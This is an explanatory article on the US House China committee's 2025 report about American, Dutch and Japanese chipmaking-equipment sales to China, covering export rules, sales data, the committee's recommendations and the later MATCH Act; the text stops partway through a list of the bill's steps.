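# "Selling the Forges of the Future": the House China committee's report on chipmaking equipment sales to China

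## The report, the equipment and the export rules it examined

*Selling the Forges of the Future* is a bipartisan report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) on the chipmaking equipment that American, Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China. The committee, which the House created to study competition with the CCP, published the report on 7 October 2025 under its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. They argue that export restrictions on named Chinese companies hamper those companies but leave others free to buy the same machines and help the restricted ones. They recommend countrywide controls on parts and servicing as well as machines.

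The committee put China's spending with the five largest toolmakers at $38 billion in 2024. It fears that China will use the machines to make chips for weapons and surveillance, dominate world chip markets, and make its economy resistant to later sanctions. The equipment gives Washington leverage because China cannot yet replace most of it. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. On the day the report was published, Krishnamoorthi said in *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) that selling China the machines to make advanced chips made even less sense than selling it the chips.

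### What the equipment does and who makes it

A fab, or chip factory, builds chips in layers on discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, a coating tool spreads a light-sensitive resist over it, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines clean the wafer, and engineers use inspection tools to find defects before the next layer goes on. The committee says making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment.

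After a machine is delivered, a fab still needs the toolmaker for repairs, calibration, spare parts and software updates, and later for newer models. The committee argues that without this continuing relationship, a fab cannot keep its production lines commercially competitive. The Dutch lithography company ASML reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that its worldwide sales of services and field upgrades grew by 26.2% in 2025, against 12.4% for new systems. It named the growing number of machines in customers' fabs as one of the main causes of the growth in services and upgrades.

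The committee investigated five companies:

- **Applied Materials** (US) sells most kinds of equipment, but not lithography machines or the "tracks" that coat and develop the resist.
- **Lam Research** (US) specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning.
- **KLA** (US) makes the tools with which fabs inspect wafers and control the process.
- **Tokyo Electron**, or TEL (Japan), makes tools for coating, developing, etching, deposition and cleaning.
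- **ASML** (Netherlands) holds about 83% of the lithography market. Canon and Nikon compete with it mainly in machines for older chips.

TEL competes directly with the American companies, so a Chinese fab that cannot buy an etching tool from Lam may be able to buy one from TEL. None of the three American companies offers an alternative to ASML's main product.

The committee estimates that the five companies together make up 80–85% of the world market. It compared their combined $97.5 billion with the $117.1 billion in global equipment billings that the industry association SEMI counted for 2024. The estimate is rough because the $97.5 billion matches the companies' total revenue, which includes servicing, so their share of machine sales alone may be somewhat lower.

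### Three classes of chip, two kinds of lithography

Engineers rank chips by "node", a figure in nanometres (nm) that once described the size of a chip's features and now gives only a rough idea of its sophistication. A smaller number means a more advanced chip. The committee sorts chips into three classes, with separate thresholds for logic chips, which compute, and for the two main kinds of memory, NAND flash and DRAM.

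| Class | Logic | NAND | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 16/14 nm and below | 128 layers or more | roughly 18 nm and below |
| Foundational | above 16/14 nm, up to 40 nm | none | none |
| Legacy | above 40 nm | below 128 layers | above 18 nm |

The advanced class broadly follows the line in US export law. For logic chips, that line is 16/14 nm, where chipmakers moved from flat transistors to more complex raised ones. China still has little capacity beyond that point, which is also the level that matters for AI processors. Most of the world's logic production uses older nodes, which remain profitable. Memory makers upgrade their fabs continually, so the memory thresholds cover most of what China produces.

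Lithography largely determines how fine a pattern a fab can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are either dry or immersion, and immersion machines produce a sharper image by shining light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a far shorter wavelength and sell for hundreds of millions of dollars each. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, as Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV immersion models, from the NXT:2000i upwards.

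That left the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, immersion machines from the middle of ASML's range. The US government began restricting them in October 2023 on the grounds that they contain some American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the restriction affected only a limited number of advanced fabs. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). A year later, the committee still counted them among the machines that only certain Chinese buyers could not get. It objects that a fab can buy an NXT:1980i for 28 nm chips and then use it to make 7 nm ones, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield.

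### The rules in October 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It began its current effort to limit Chinese production of advanced chips in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and has extended the rules several times since. In the largest recent package, in December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to its main blacklist and placed new controls on 24 types of equipment, by the count in Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

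By October 2025 more than three dozen types of tool were under countrywide control, so exporters needed a licence to sell them to any buyer in China. BIS had limited these controls to tools that fabs use only for advanced chips, to avoid disrupting the production of older ones. Most of a fab's equipment is not so specialised. Many etching, deposition and cleaning tools are "node-agnostic", meaning that both advanced and older production lines need them. BIS restricted these only for particular buyers, so any other Chinese company could import them without a US licence.

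The committee identifies the particular buyers from three government lists, which have quite different effects:

- The **Entity List**, which BIS keeps, names foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence.
- The Treasury's list of **Chinese military-industrial companies** bars Americans from certain investments in them.
- The Pentagon's **Chinese military company list**, under section 1260H of a 2021 defence act, identifies companies with ties to China's military or to its programme for sharing civilian technology with the military.

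The committee calls a company on any of the three lists, or a known affiliate of one, a "restricted entity". Only the Entity List directly controls exports, so a sale to a restricted entity may not need a licence. BIS can also license sales to companies on the Entity List. When it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial (refusal unless the applicant shows good reason) only to equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. It reviewed applications for everything else case by case.

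BIS also controls exports by use. Exports to a fab that makes advanced chips require a licence even if BIS has never listed the fab, and the memory maker CXMT is the main example. Since October 2022, US persons (companies as well as individuals) have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including by servicing machines already in a fab.

### How far US law reaches foreign machines

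TEL builds machines in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, where US export law does not ordinarily apply. BIS uses foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) to claim US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods because of the American technology behind them. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two of these rules for chipmaking equipment. One covers certain advanced tools bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but only when the transaction involves a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gave 16 entries that mark in December 2024.

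Under either rule, a foreign machine comes within US jurisdiction if its maker produced it directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology, or if it contains a part from such a plant. The last test is the broadest because almost every modern tool contains chips. BIS presumes that every chip was made with at least one American-derived tool, and it tells exporters to treat a single chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies.

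The United States could in principle claim authority over nearly every advanced machine that ASML and TEL sell, but BIS lets companies generally ship without a US licence under the new rules from the 33 countries listed in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS reasoned that these countries' governments belong to the international export control arrangements and have the legal power to control the tools themselves. South Korea, Malaysia and Israel also produce chipmaking tools but are not on the list, so a Japanese company shipping certain node-agnostic tools from a Malaysian factory to a Footnote 5 buyer still needs a US licence.

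Japan and the Netherlands have controls similar to the American ones on exports of advanced tools to China as a whole, and they also restrict some specified tools depending on the buyer. According to the committee, neither they nor any other ally had stopped their companies from supplying the full range of tools and services to the buyers listed by the United States.

Whether a toolmaker needed a US licence depended on both the buyer and the seller. In December 2022 BIS added PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker with close ties to the telecoms company Huawei, to the Entity List. It did not then list SwaySure, a Shenzhen memory maker under the same state-owned parent. In the autumn of 2024, Lam would have needed a BIS licence to sell PXW an ordinary node-agnostic etching tool. It could have sold the same tool to SwaySure without one, provided it had no reason to think that SwaySure would use it for advanced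 chips. TEL, shipping from Japan, would in most cases have needed no US licence for either sale. BIS listed SwaySure that December, so Lam then needed a licence to sell to it too, while TEL's position under US law stayed largely the same. The customer lists that the committee obtained fit this pattern. SwaySure was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, while PXW was among the top 30 only for ASML and TEL.

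BIS knew that an unlisted company could replace a listed one as a buyer. Since December 2024 it has told exporters to investigate before supplying a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a listed company, or one that asks for servicing first designed for such a company. On 30 September 2025, a week before the committee published its report, BIS went further with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended a listing to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one. The rule extended listings only from parent to subsidiary, so it would not have covered SwaySure, a sister company of the listed PXW, unless BIS had also listed their parent. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

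### How the committee investigated

The committee was concerned about the Shenzhen companies before it opened its inquiry. On 16 October 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to restrict SwaySure and two other chipmakers, Pengxinxu and SiEn. Their letter, which they released as *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Urge Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024), described the companies as parts of a hidden Huawei network. All three were on the Entity List by the end of the year.

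The two lawmakers also wrote to the Japanese and Dutch governments that month. According to The Japan Times, they warned Japan's ambassador in a letter of 15 October that if Japan did not tighten its rules, the United States could impose its own curbs on Japanese companies or deny US chip subsidies to toolmakers that sell to China.

The investigation proper began on 7 November 2024 with letters to the five toolmakers. The questions, which the committee published in *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024), largely determined what it could later report. It asked each company for:

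- its Chinese revenue since fiscal 2022, including the part that came from state-owned buyers
- its revenue from companies on the three lists, with separate figures for those already listed at the time of the sale
- its US export licence applications since January 2021
- the models it had shipped to China and the most advanced node each could handle
- its top 30 Chinese customers

Lam missed the original deadline of 1 December for answering the committee and then an extension to 19 December, according to DIGITIMES. On 10 February 2025 the committee complained in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025) that Lam had failed to disclose its sales, and demanded full compliance. The dispute was evidently over by October, when the committee wrote that all five companies had cooperated.

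The committee did not look for illegal conduct and alleges none. Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with the applicable export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. At several stages, committee staff gave each company summaries of the findings and recommendations that concerned it, offered to discuss them in person, and incorporated the comments they considered appropriate. The committee assumed that the figures the companies supplied were accurate.

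## What the sales figures show and how far they can be trusted

### The rise from 2022 to 2024

Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers $38 billion in fiscal 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculates that this was 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' combined revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. According to the committee's press release, the share was highest at TEL (44%), followed by Lam (42%), KLA (41%), and ASML and Applied (36% each). *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry* (Yang, 2025) gives 44% for KLA. The discrepancy is unexplained, but it barely affects the total because KLA is small relative to the others.

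Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) describes the $38 billion too narrowly, as spending on "sophisticated gear". The total also includes servicing and tools for older chips.

An endnote gives some of the toolmakers' commercial explanation for the increase. Customers outside China cut their capital spending in 2023, these companies said, and they made up the lost revenue by shipping backlogged orders from 2021 and 2022 to China. The committee's figures support the first claim, since they imply that the five companies' revenue outside China fell from roughly $68 billion in 2022 to about $60 billion in 2024. That drop would have raised China's share even if sales to China had stayed flat.

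But sales to China also grew by about $15 billion, and the backlog may explain part of that growth. If the backlog was large, some of the 2024 total reflects purchases that Chinese fabs had decided on before the American controls of October 2022, and sales should have dropped once the toolmakers had filled those orders. The committee gives no figures for the backlog, so its contribution is unknown, but the machines reached China either way.

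The $38 billion is also approximate, because the committee added together fiscal years that end at different times (Applied's in late October, ASML's in December). It converted ASML's euros at $1.14 and TEL's yen at $0.0071 in every year, which keeps currency swings out of the growth figures but means the dollar amounts are not what the sales were worth at the time. Neither problem is big enough to cast doubt on a 66% rise. Outsiders can check the totals against the China revenue that toolmakers publish, but they cannot check most of the figures on individual groups of customers, for which the committee cites only documents in its own files.

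### State-owned and restricted customers

Chinese state-owned companies spent $9.5 billion with the toolmakers in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. Their share of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue rose from 42% to 69%. This $16.7 billion increase is larger than the growth in the toolmakers' total sales in China, so all other customers there together must have bought slightly less in 2024 than in 2022.

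The committee counts a company as state-owned if the Chinese state ultimately owns at least 50.1% of it, and it relied on the ownership information reported to it. It takes the 69% figure as a sign that the state owns most of China's chip industry, but the figure can't support that claim. A company equipping a new fab buys far more machines than one running an old fab, so shares of equipment spending during a building boom may differ considerably from shares of the industry.

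Eight companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Five of them are restricted entities:

- **SMIC**'s Beijing company
- **YMTC**, China's largest maker of NAND memory
- **SwaySure**, **Pengxinxu** and **SiEn**, the three chipmakers that the committee's leaders linked to Huawei in October 2024

SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and YMTC since December 2022. BIS listed the other three only in December 2024, when the period was almost over. The memory maker CXMT, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, bought from four of the toolmakers. Its sister company CXJD, which was not a restricted entity, bought from all five.

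These rankings show that the toolmakers shared important customers, but not how much each customer spent or how much of that spending came after the customer was listed.

### Two ways to count restricted sales

The committee measures sales to restricted entities in two ways. The narrower measure includes a sale only if the buyer was already restricted at the time. The broader one includes all sales since 2022 to any company that was restricted by February 2025, even if the listing came long after the sale. The two give very different results for 2024, shown here as shares of worldwide revenue:

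| Companies | Buyer already restricted | Buyer restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and TEL | 9% | 19% |

The committee attributes much of the gap to the December 2024 listings, which came after fiscal 2024 had ended for four of the five companies. For example, if Lam sold SwaySure an etching tool in the spring of 2024, the sale counts under the broader measure but not the narrower one.

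The committee found that 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024, excluding Applied, came from "currently restricted" companies. This is the broader measure, which includes sales to companies that were not yet restricted when they bought. It shows how much equipment reached companies that Washington came to see as a threat. The narrower measure, which counts only sales to companies already restricted at the time, is the better guide to how companies responded to restrictions.

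On the narrower measure, the three American companies together sold $786 million to restricted entities in 2024, TEL sold $1.23 billion and ASML sold $2.98 billion. The American total fell by 56% from 2022, from 3.4% of the companies' worldwide revenue to 1.5%, while sales by ASML and TEL more than tripled. The committee concludes that American controls held back American companies while their foreign competitors kept selling.

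The contrast is real, but the tripling overstates how much ASML and TEL changed their behaviour. The narrower measure rises whenever the US government lists an existing customer, even if that customer buys no more than before. The government added YMTC and PXW to the Entity List in December 2022, so their purchases from TEL earlier that year did not count, but the same purchases in 2024 would have. Restricted sales as a share of ASML's and TEL's Chinese revenue grew by only 50%.

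ASML's $2.98 billion is also weak evidence of lost American business, since ASML has no American rival in lithography. TEL's $1.23 billion is more relevant because TEL competes directly with Applied and Lam.

Applied's data do not fit either measure. The company reported its revenue from entities listed as of November 2024, without their affiliates. Its figure therefore includes some sales from before the buyer was listed, which makes it too high for the narrower measure, and omits sales to affiliates, which makes it too low. The committee left Applied out of the broader comparisons but included it in the narrower ones. The committee reports that from 2022 to early 2025, Lam received close to 4% of its worldwide revenue from buyers that were already restricted, compared with 2% for Applied and 1% for KLA. Lam and KLA can be fairly compared, but Applied's 2% is only a rough estimate.

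Note 86 contains a more serious inconsistency. In it, the committee writes that American sales on the narrower measure, to companies restricted at the time, "remained roughly steady", growing 16% over two years, while sales on the broader measure decreased. In the main text, sales on the narrower measure fell by 56%. The most likely explanation is that the note swaps the two definitions, since reversing them removes the conflict. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the underlying data are unpublished, so the 56% fall is less certain than the main text makes it appear.

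### Lam's sales in 2023 and 2024

The committee suspects that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted Chinese companies to others that were taking over their role. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, sales to buyers already restricted fell from 29% to 7% of Lam's Chinese revenue, but on the broader measure, sales to restricted companies rose from $1.7 billion (39%) to $3.7 billion (59%).

These figures are enough to reconstruct Lam's Chinese revenue approximately, on the assumption that no customer came off the lists before February 2025:

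| Lam's Chinese customers | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | $1.3bn | $0.4bn | −$0.9bn |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4bn | $3.3bn | +$2.9bn |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.7bn | $2.6bn | −$0.1bn |
| Total | $4.4bn | $6.3bn | +$1.9bn |

The committee writes that Lam shifted $900 million in sales away from restricted customers and $2 billion to their substitutes. But the $2 billion is the net growth of the first two rows combined. Sales to the supposed substitutes alone grew by about $2.9 billion.

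The committee also argues that Lam's overall growth in China cannot explain the pattern, because the narrower measure fell by 22 percentage points as a share of Chinese revenue while the broader one rose by nearly as much, 20 points. But the broader measure includes the companies counted in the narrower one, so the similar changes do not show that one group replaced the other. The share of the later-restricted companies alone rose by 42 points, from 10% to 52%. The share of companies that were already restricted fell by about half that amount, and the share of companies still unrestricted in February 2025 fell by the other half.

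On the simplest reading, redirected orders could explain about $0.9 billion of the $2.9 billion increase. The remaining $2 billion was additional business, possibly from new fabs buying their first equipment.

TEL's sales provide a rough test of the effect of American licensing, because in most cases American law did not stop TEL from supplying listed companies. Its sales to buyers that were already restricted rose in absolute terms from 2023 to 2024. Yet the share of its Chinese revenue from companies that the US government restricted later also rose, from about 23% to 30%. This suggests that those companies were expanding for reasons that had little to do with American licensing.

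The shift at Lam was much larger, however, as would be expected if licensing had pushed some orders from companies on the Entity List to companies not on it. This is also plausible because SwaySure and Pengxinxu have the same state-owned parent as PXW, which was already on the list. New fabs probably account for most of the increase and redirected orders for some of it, but measuring how much would require order dates and tool types for each customer.

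In one year, Lam sold more than $3 billion of equipment and services to companies that the US government had not yet restricted but would by February 2025. Listing companies one at a time was too slow to stop those sales, so the committee's broader argument does not depend on Lam's motives.

### ASML's machines, by number and by value

ASML's figures are the most detailed in the investigation, because the committee could compare confidential data on Chinese sales with the worldwide totals in the company's annual report. China's share of the machines ASML sold rose quickly:

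| Machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

About 250 of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, yet China provided only 36% of its revenue that year. The main reason is that none of the machines sold to China were EUV models, which are far more expensive. The 36% is also a share of all revenue, including servicing. China's share of ASML's machine sales alone was 41% by value, according to Nikkei figures cited by Tom's Hardware. On these figures, a machine sold to China brought in roughly half as much on average as one sold elsewhere.

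The 59% is therefore the better measure of how much lithography capacity China was adding, while the 36% measures how much ASML depended on Chinese customers. Weaker demand elsewhere may also account for part of the increase in the unit shares, as the toolmakers said of their sales in general.

China's orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while its orders for the more advanced NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero under the new Dutch restrictions. Weaker demand elsewhere cannot explain this change in which machines China ordered. The committee says in its press release that China appears to be stockpiling machines just below the level of the restrictions. Alternatively, fabs may have been equipping lines for 28 nm chips, for which the NXT:1980i is suitable, and buying the best model still available. The number of orders alone is not enough to tell which explanation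 is right.

### Export licences for SMIC

The committee obtained licensing records from two toolmakers that had applied to BIS to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved more than half of the applications in each case:

| Outcome | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
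| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

Of the applications that BIS either approved or denied, it approved 83% for the first company and 89% for the second, so being on the Entity List did not amount to a ban for SMIC. The permissive licensing policy of December 2020 allowed these approvals.

The counts show little about what SMIC gained. The records did not specify the items that BIS approved, and the committee concedes that the approvals were "very likely not for advanced SME" and may have been for older chips. One licence might cover a few spare parts and another a whole set of machines. The second toolmaker also usually named several SMIC affiliates in a single application. The committee does not give the approvals by year, so it is unclear whether BIS became stricter after October 2022.

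BIS was slower to approve some applications for newer fabs. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of these applications that the committee saw. This may have had little effect on the fabs, because ASML could send most items from the Netherlands instead.

### Sales since 2024

China's share of the toolmakers' business has fallen since the period the committee studied. In October 2025 Mark Dougherty, president of TEL's American unit, told Reuters that the industry's Chinese sales had started to decline that year, partly because of new regulations. The committee's data for the first months of 2025 also show ASML and TEL selling less to restricted entities than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. Those data end in March and April, too early to show a lasting change.

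China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's total machine sales grew by 12.4% over the same period, so the value of its machine sales to China fell by only about a tenth. ASML's chief executive had predicted a larger drop in China's share, to "a bit over 25%" in 2025.

Applied lost more business in China at first. China's share of its revenue fell from a peak of 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2024 to 29% by late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, blamed American controls and said foreign competitors could still supply Chinese customers that Applied could not, TrendForce reports. The company estimated that the restrictions affected about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that share in fiscal 2025.

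By 2026, demand for AI chips was lowering China's share of revenue even where Chinese sales held steady. Applied Materials (2026) reported Chinese revenue of $2.51 billion for the quarter that ended in July, down slightly from $2.55 billion a year earlier. China's share fell from 35% to 28% because Applied's total revenue grew by 25%. Total revenue in the following quarter was 53% higher than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

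The lower shares are consistent with the toolmakers' claim that 2024 was a temporary peak, but tighter controls and the AI boom would also have lowered them. The lower shares do not show that China has stopped buying. According to the Nikkei analysis cited by Tom's Hardware, China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Singapore grew by more than 17% in 2025, to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion. Some of this equipment may be American, since companies such as KLA have factories in the region. In a later investigation, into AI chip smuggling, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment.

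## The proposed controls on sales, parts and servicing, and what Washington did

Because the Entity List had lagged behind China's new fabs, the committee wants BIS to control equipment by type, regardless of who in China is buying it. Two of its nine recommendations set out the main controls, one on machines and the other on the components Chinese toolmakers use to build their own. No recommendation is devoted to servicing, although the committee's boldest claim about its plan depends on it.

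### A countrywide ban on sales

BIS's existing countrywide controls define tools by their technical parameters. The House Select Committee on the CCP warns that toolmakers can design and sell machines that fall just outside these limits but still help fabs make advanced chips. It proposes defining the tools by wafer size instead. The largest wafers in use are 300 mm across. Fabs use them widely for chips at around 90 nm and below, and exclusively for advanced and foundational chips, so a tool that cannot process them is no use on an advanced production line.

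Exporters would need a licence to sell any 300 mm tool to any buyer in China, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The committee would allow licences only where a Chinese company already makes a substantial quantity of a comparable tool. The committee does not explain this exception, but withholding a machine that China can make would achieve little, and selling it would take business from the Chinese maker.

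Some important tools would escape the wafer test, so the committee would also control everything in classes 3B993 and 3B994 of the US export control list. BIS already uses these classes to restrict sales to particular fabs. They cover node-agnostic tools for etching, deposition, cleaning, heat treatment, ion implantation and process control, as well as older immersion lithography machines such as ASML's NXT:1980i. Under a countrywide ban, a buyer could no longer get an NXT:1980i by saying it was for 28 nm chips.

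Wafer size is an imprecise test, however. The committee says it is targeting advanced and foundational production, but fabs also use 300 mm wafers for chips between 40 and 90 nm, which it classes as legacy. In note 126 it accepts that the control would affect a significant amount of legacy production and suggests that BIS could let toolmakers keep servicing existing legacy fabs that pose no major security risk. This exemption would keep those fabs running but would not let them buy more machines.

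The committee would prefer the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose the same ban themselves. If they refuse, it wants BIS to use the foreign direct product rule, since nearly every tool contains a chip made with American technology. The committee calls this "straightforward", and legally it may be, because BIS would mainly have to extend its countrywide rule to ordinary tools and end the exemption for allied countries. But both governments object to American control over their exports, so it would be much harder diplomatically.

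### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Because a ban on foreign machines would give Chinese toolmakers a captive market, the committee also proposes denying them parts. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, and some of these are very hard to replace. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Chinese toolmakers lack optics of that quality. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with the same state-owned parent as PXW and SwaySure, is trying to close the gap. One of its affiliates makes optical machinery, and another has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine that SMIC is testing.

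The committee would have BIS choose which parts to restrict instead of listing them itself. BIS would publish a proposed rule and ask the industry which components matter most. Companies could answer in confidence because their supply chains are commercially sensitive. BIS would then impose the restrictions and revise the list every year. The consultation would draw on the people who know the machines best, but some of them sell the parts and have a reason to play down their importance.

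The committee also expects the bans on machines and parts to reinforce each other. Under narrow controls, Chinese companies can replace one type of foreign tool at a time while learning from busy fabs that otherwise run on imported equipment. Broad controls would force them to develop every type of tool and the parts at once, for a shrinking number of Chinese fabs.

### Servicing and General Prohibition 10

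Two of the committee's broader recommendations cover servicing. Recommendation I asks allied governments to align their policies on technical servicing with American policy, and recommendation III asks them to restrict servicing and personal support for advanced fabs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* also argues for matching controls, but it overstates how broad the American restrictions are, since American companies can still serve many older fabs.

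If allies do not act, the committee wants BIS to use General Prohibition 10. This part of the US export regulations forbids anyone, American or foreign, to service, use or otherwise deal in an item under US jurisdiction while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability. The committee gives two reasons why servicing an advanced Chinese fab could break this rule:

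- The fab may have acquired its equipment illegally. Since December 2024, Chinese toolmakers have needed a BIS licence to transfer many kinds of equipment to restricted entities, and the committee sees a high risk that other buyers are diverting American tools to them.
- The fab may be making chips illegally. It needs a US licence to make any chip for Huawei, and the committee says SMIC is "purportedly" making Huawei's Ascend AI chips without one.

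Under the second argument, ASML could sell a machine legally and later be unable to repair it because of the chips the fab had made with it. BIS would only need to issue guidance saying such violations are likely at advanced fabs. Toolmakers could then no longer claim they didn't know, and would need a licence to continue.

The route is quick because it relies on an existing rule, but it depends on violations that the committee did not investigate. The report calls them likely or purported and offers no proof about particular machines. BIS would also have to rely on the American technology in the machines or their chips to claim jurisdiction over Dutch and Japanese equipment.

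The committee's one exception would let BIS license servicing needed to protect the integrity of a controlled machine, such as some lithography machines. The committee does not say what it wants to protect them from. Regular visits might let a toolmaker check that nobody had moved, altered or dismantled a machine.

ASML's business in China shows why the committee wants servicing controls and how hard they would be to enforce. One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in Beijing, and news reports say the company is upgrading it. A ban on shipping new machines would not stop the centre from repairing old ones.

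Some of ASML's US licence applications for SwaySure and SiEn also named its Chinese repair subsidiaries. The committee concludes that ASML was trying to use its American subsidiaries to meet these fabs' full maintenance needs. The applications do suggest that ASML wanted to supply some items from the United States, which would give Washington leverage over Dutch servicing. But the committee does not identify the items, so it is unclear how much leverage Washington would have.

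### Would advanced production "grind to a halt"?

The committee predicts that without the toolmakers' annual sales, China's advanced chip production "would grind to a halt" and its foundational production would stop growing. The first prediction does not follow from a ban on sales alone, because if some fabs can keep making 28 nm chips on the machines they own, other fabs can keep making 7 nm chips on theirs.

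China already owns many chipmaking machines. ASML alone sold it about 250 lithography machines in 2024, and SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei by 2023. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The committee cited an outside analysis that put the figure at about 800,000, falling to 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with AI chips. Huawei would not need a steady supply of new lithography machines to reach either 2025 figure, though both are far below the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to deploy at home that year.

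According to the outside analysis, a sales ban would limit memory production most. CXMT would need more equipment to carry out its plan to make high-bandwidth memory in volume. The ban could therefore keep China's output of AI chips low without stopping it.

A servicing ban could turn a freeze in Chinese chipmaking into a decline. Parts wear out and machines lose their calibration, so a fab without support would make fewer chips or more defective ones. But the committee does not estimate how long this would take, how many spare parts Chinese fabs have stockpiled, or how well their own engineers could maintain the machines. China's advanced logic production has continued under the American restrictions on servicing since 2022, though it has grown only slowly. Those restrictions are only a partial test, because ASML and TEL could still support many of the machines. The committee's exception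 for lithography would also let support continue for some of the machines that China would find hardest to replace.

In its conclusion, the committee makes the more modest claim that relying on Chinese equipment would "slow" China's production of advanced chips and make it harder and more expensive for China to develop highly advanced chipmaking machines. The committee's evidence supports a slowdown much better than a halt.

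### The other recommendations

Besides the controls on machines and components, the committee recommends that the government:

- align allied controls with American ones, using trade deals and tariff reductions as incentives (I)
- automatically add makers of logic chips at 45 nm or below to the Entity List, add CXMT, and stop allied as well as American sales to restricted entities (III)
- prevent diversion by covering every affiliate of a listed fab, inspecting fabs and tracking the location of machines (IV)
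- bar fabs anywhere in the world from using Chinese tools alongside American or allied ones (V)
- give BIS more money, more staff and better computer systems (VII)
- pay whistleblowers who report serious export violations (VIII)
- support American and allied toolmakers through training, recruitment and regular consultation (IX)

### The Affiliates Rule

The committee asked for an ownership threshold lower than the Affiliates Rule's 50% for affiliates of Chinese fabs, and pointed out that Chinese companies can help each other evade controls without any ownership link. The administration soon moved away from what the committee wanted on affiliates.

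BIS instead suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension was still in force in early December 2026. While the suspension lasts, the Entity List's licence requirement does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so BIS has to list them separately.

### The MATCH Act

Congress took up the committee's ideas more readily. In November 2025, House members held a hearing on gaps in the equipment controls. On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act. Moolenaar was one of ten original cosponsors, five from each party. A supporter quoted in his office's announcement, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, cited the committee's investigation as evidence that China was exploiting loopholes. Two weeks later, the committee's report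 on how China acquires advanced AI, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), recommended passing the bill.

The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would have required BIS and the State Department to act in three steps:

1. Within 60 days, they would list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume to the standard of the market leader. They would also list the facilities to cut off.
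2. They would immediately start pressing allied governments to adopt matching controls.
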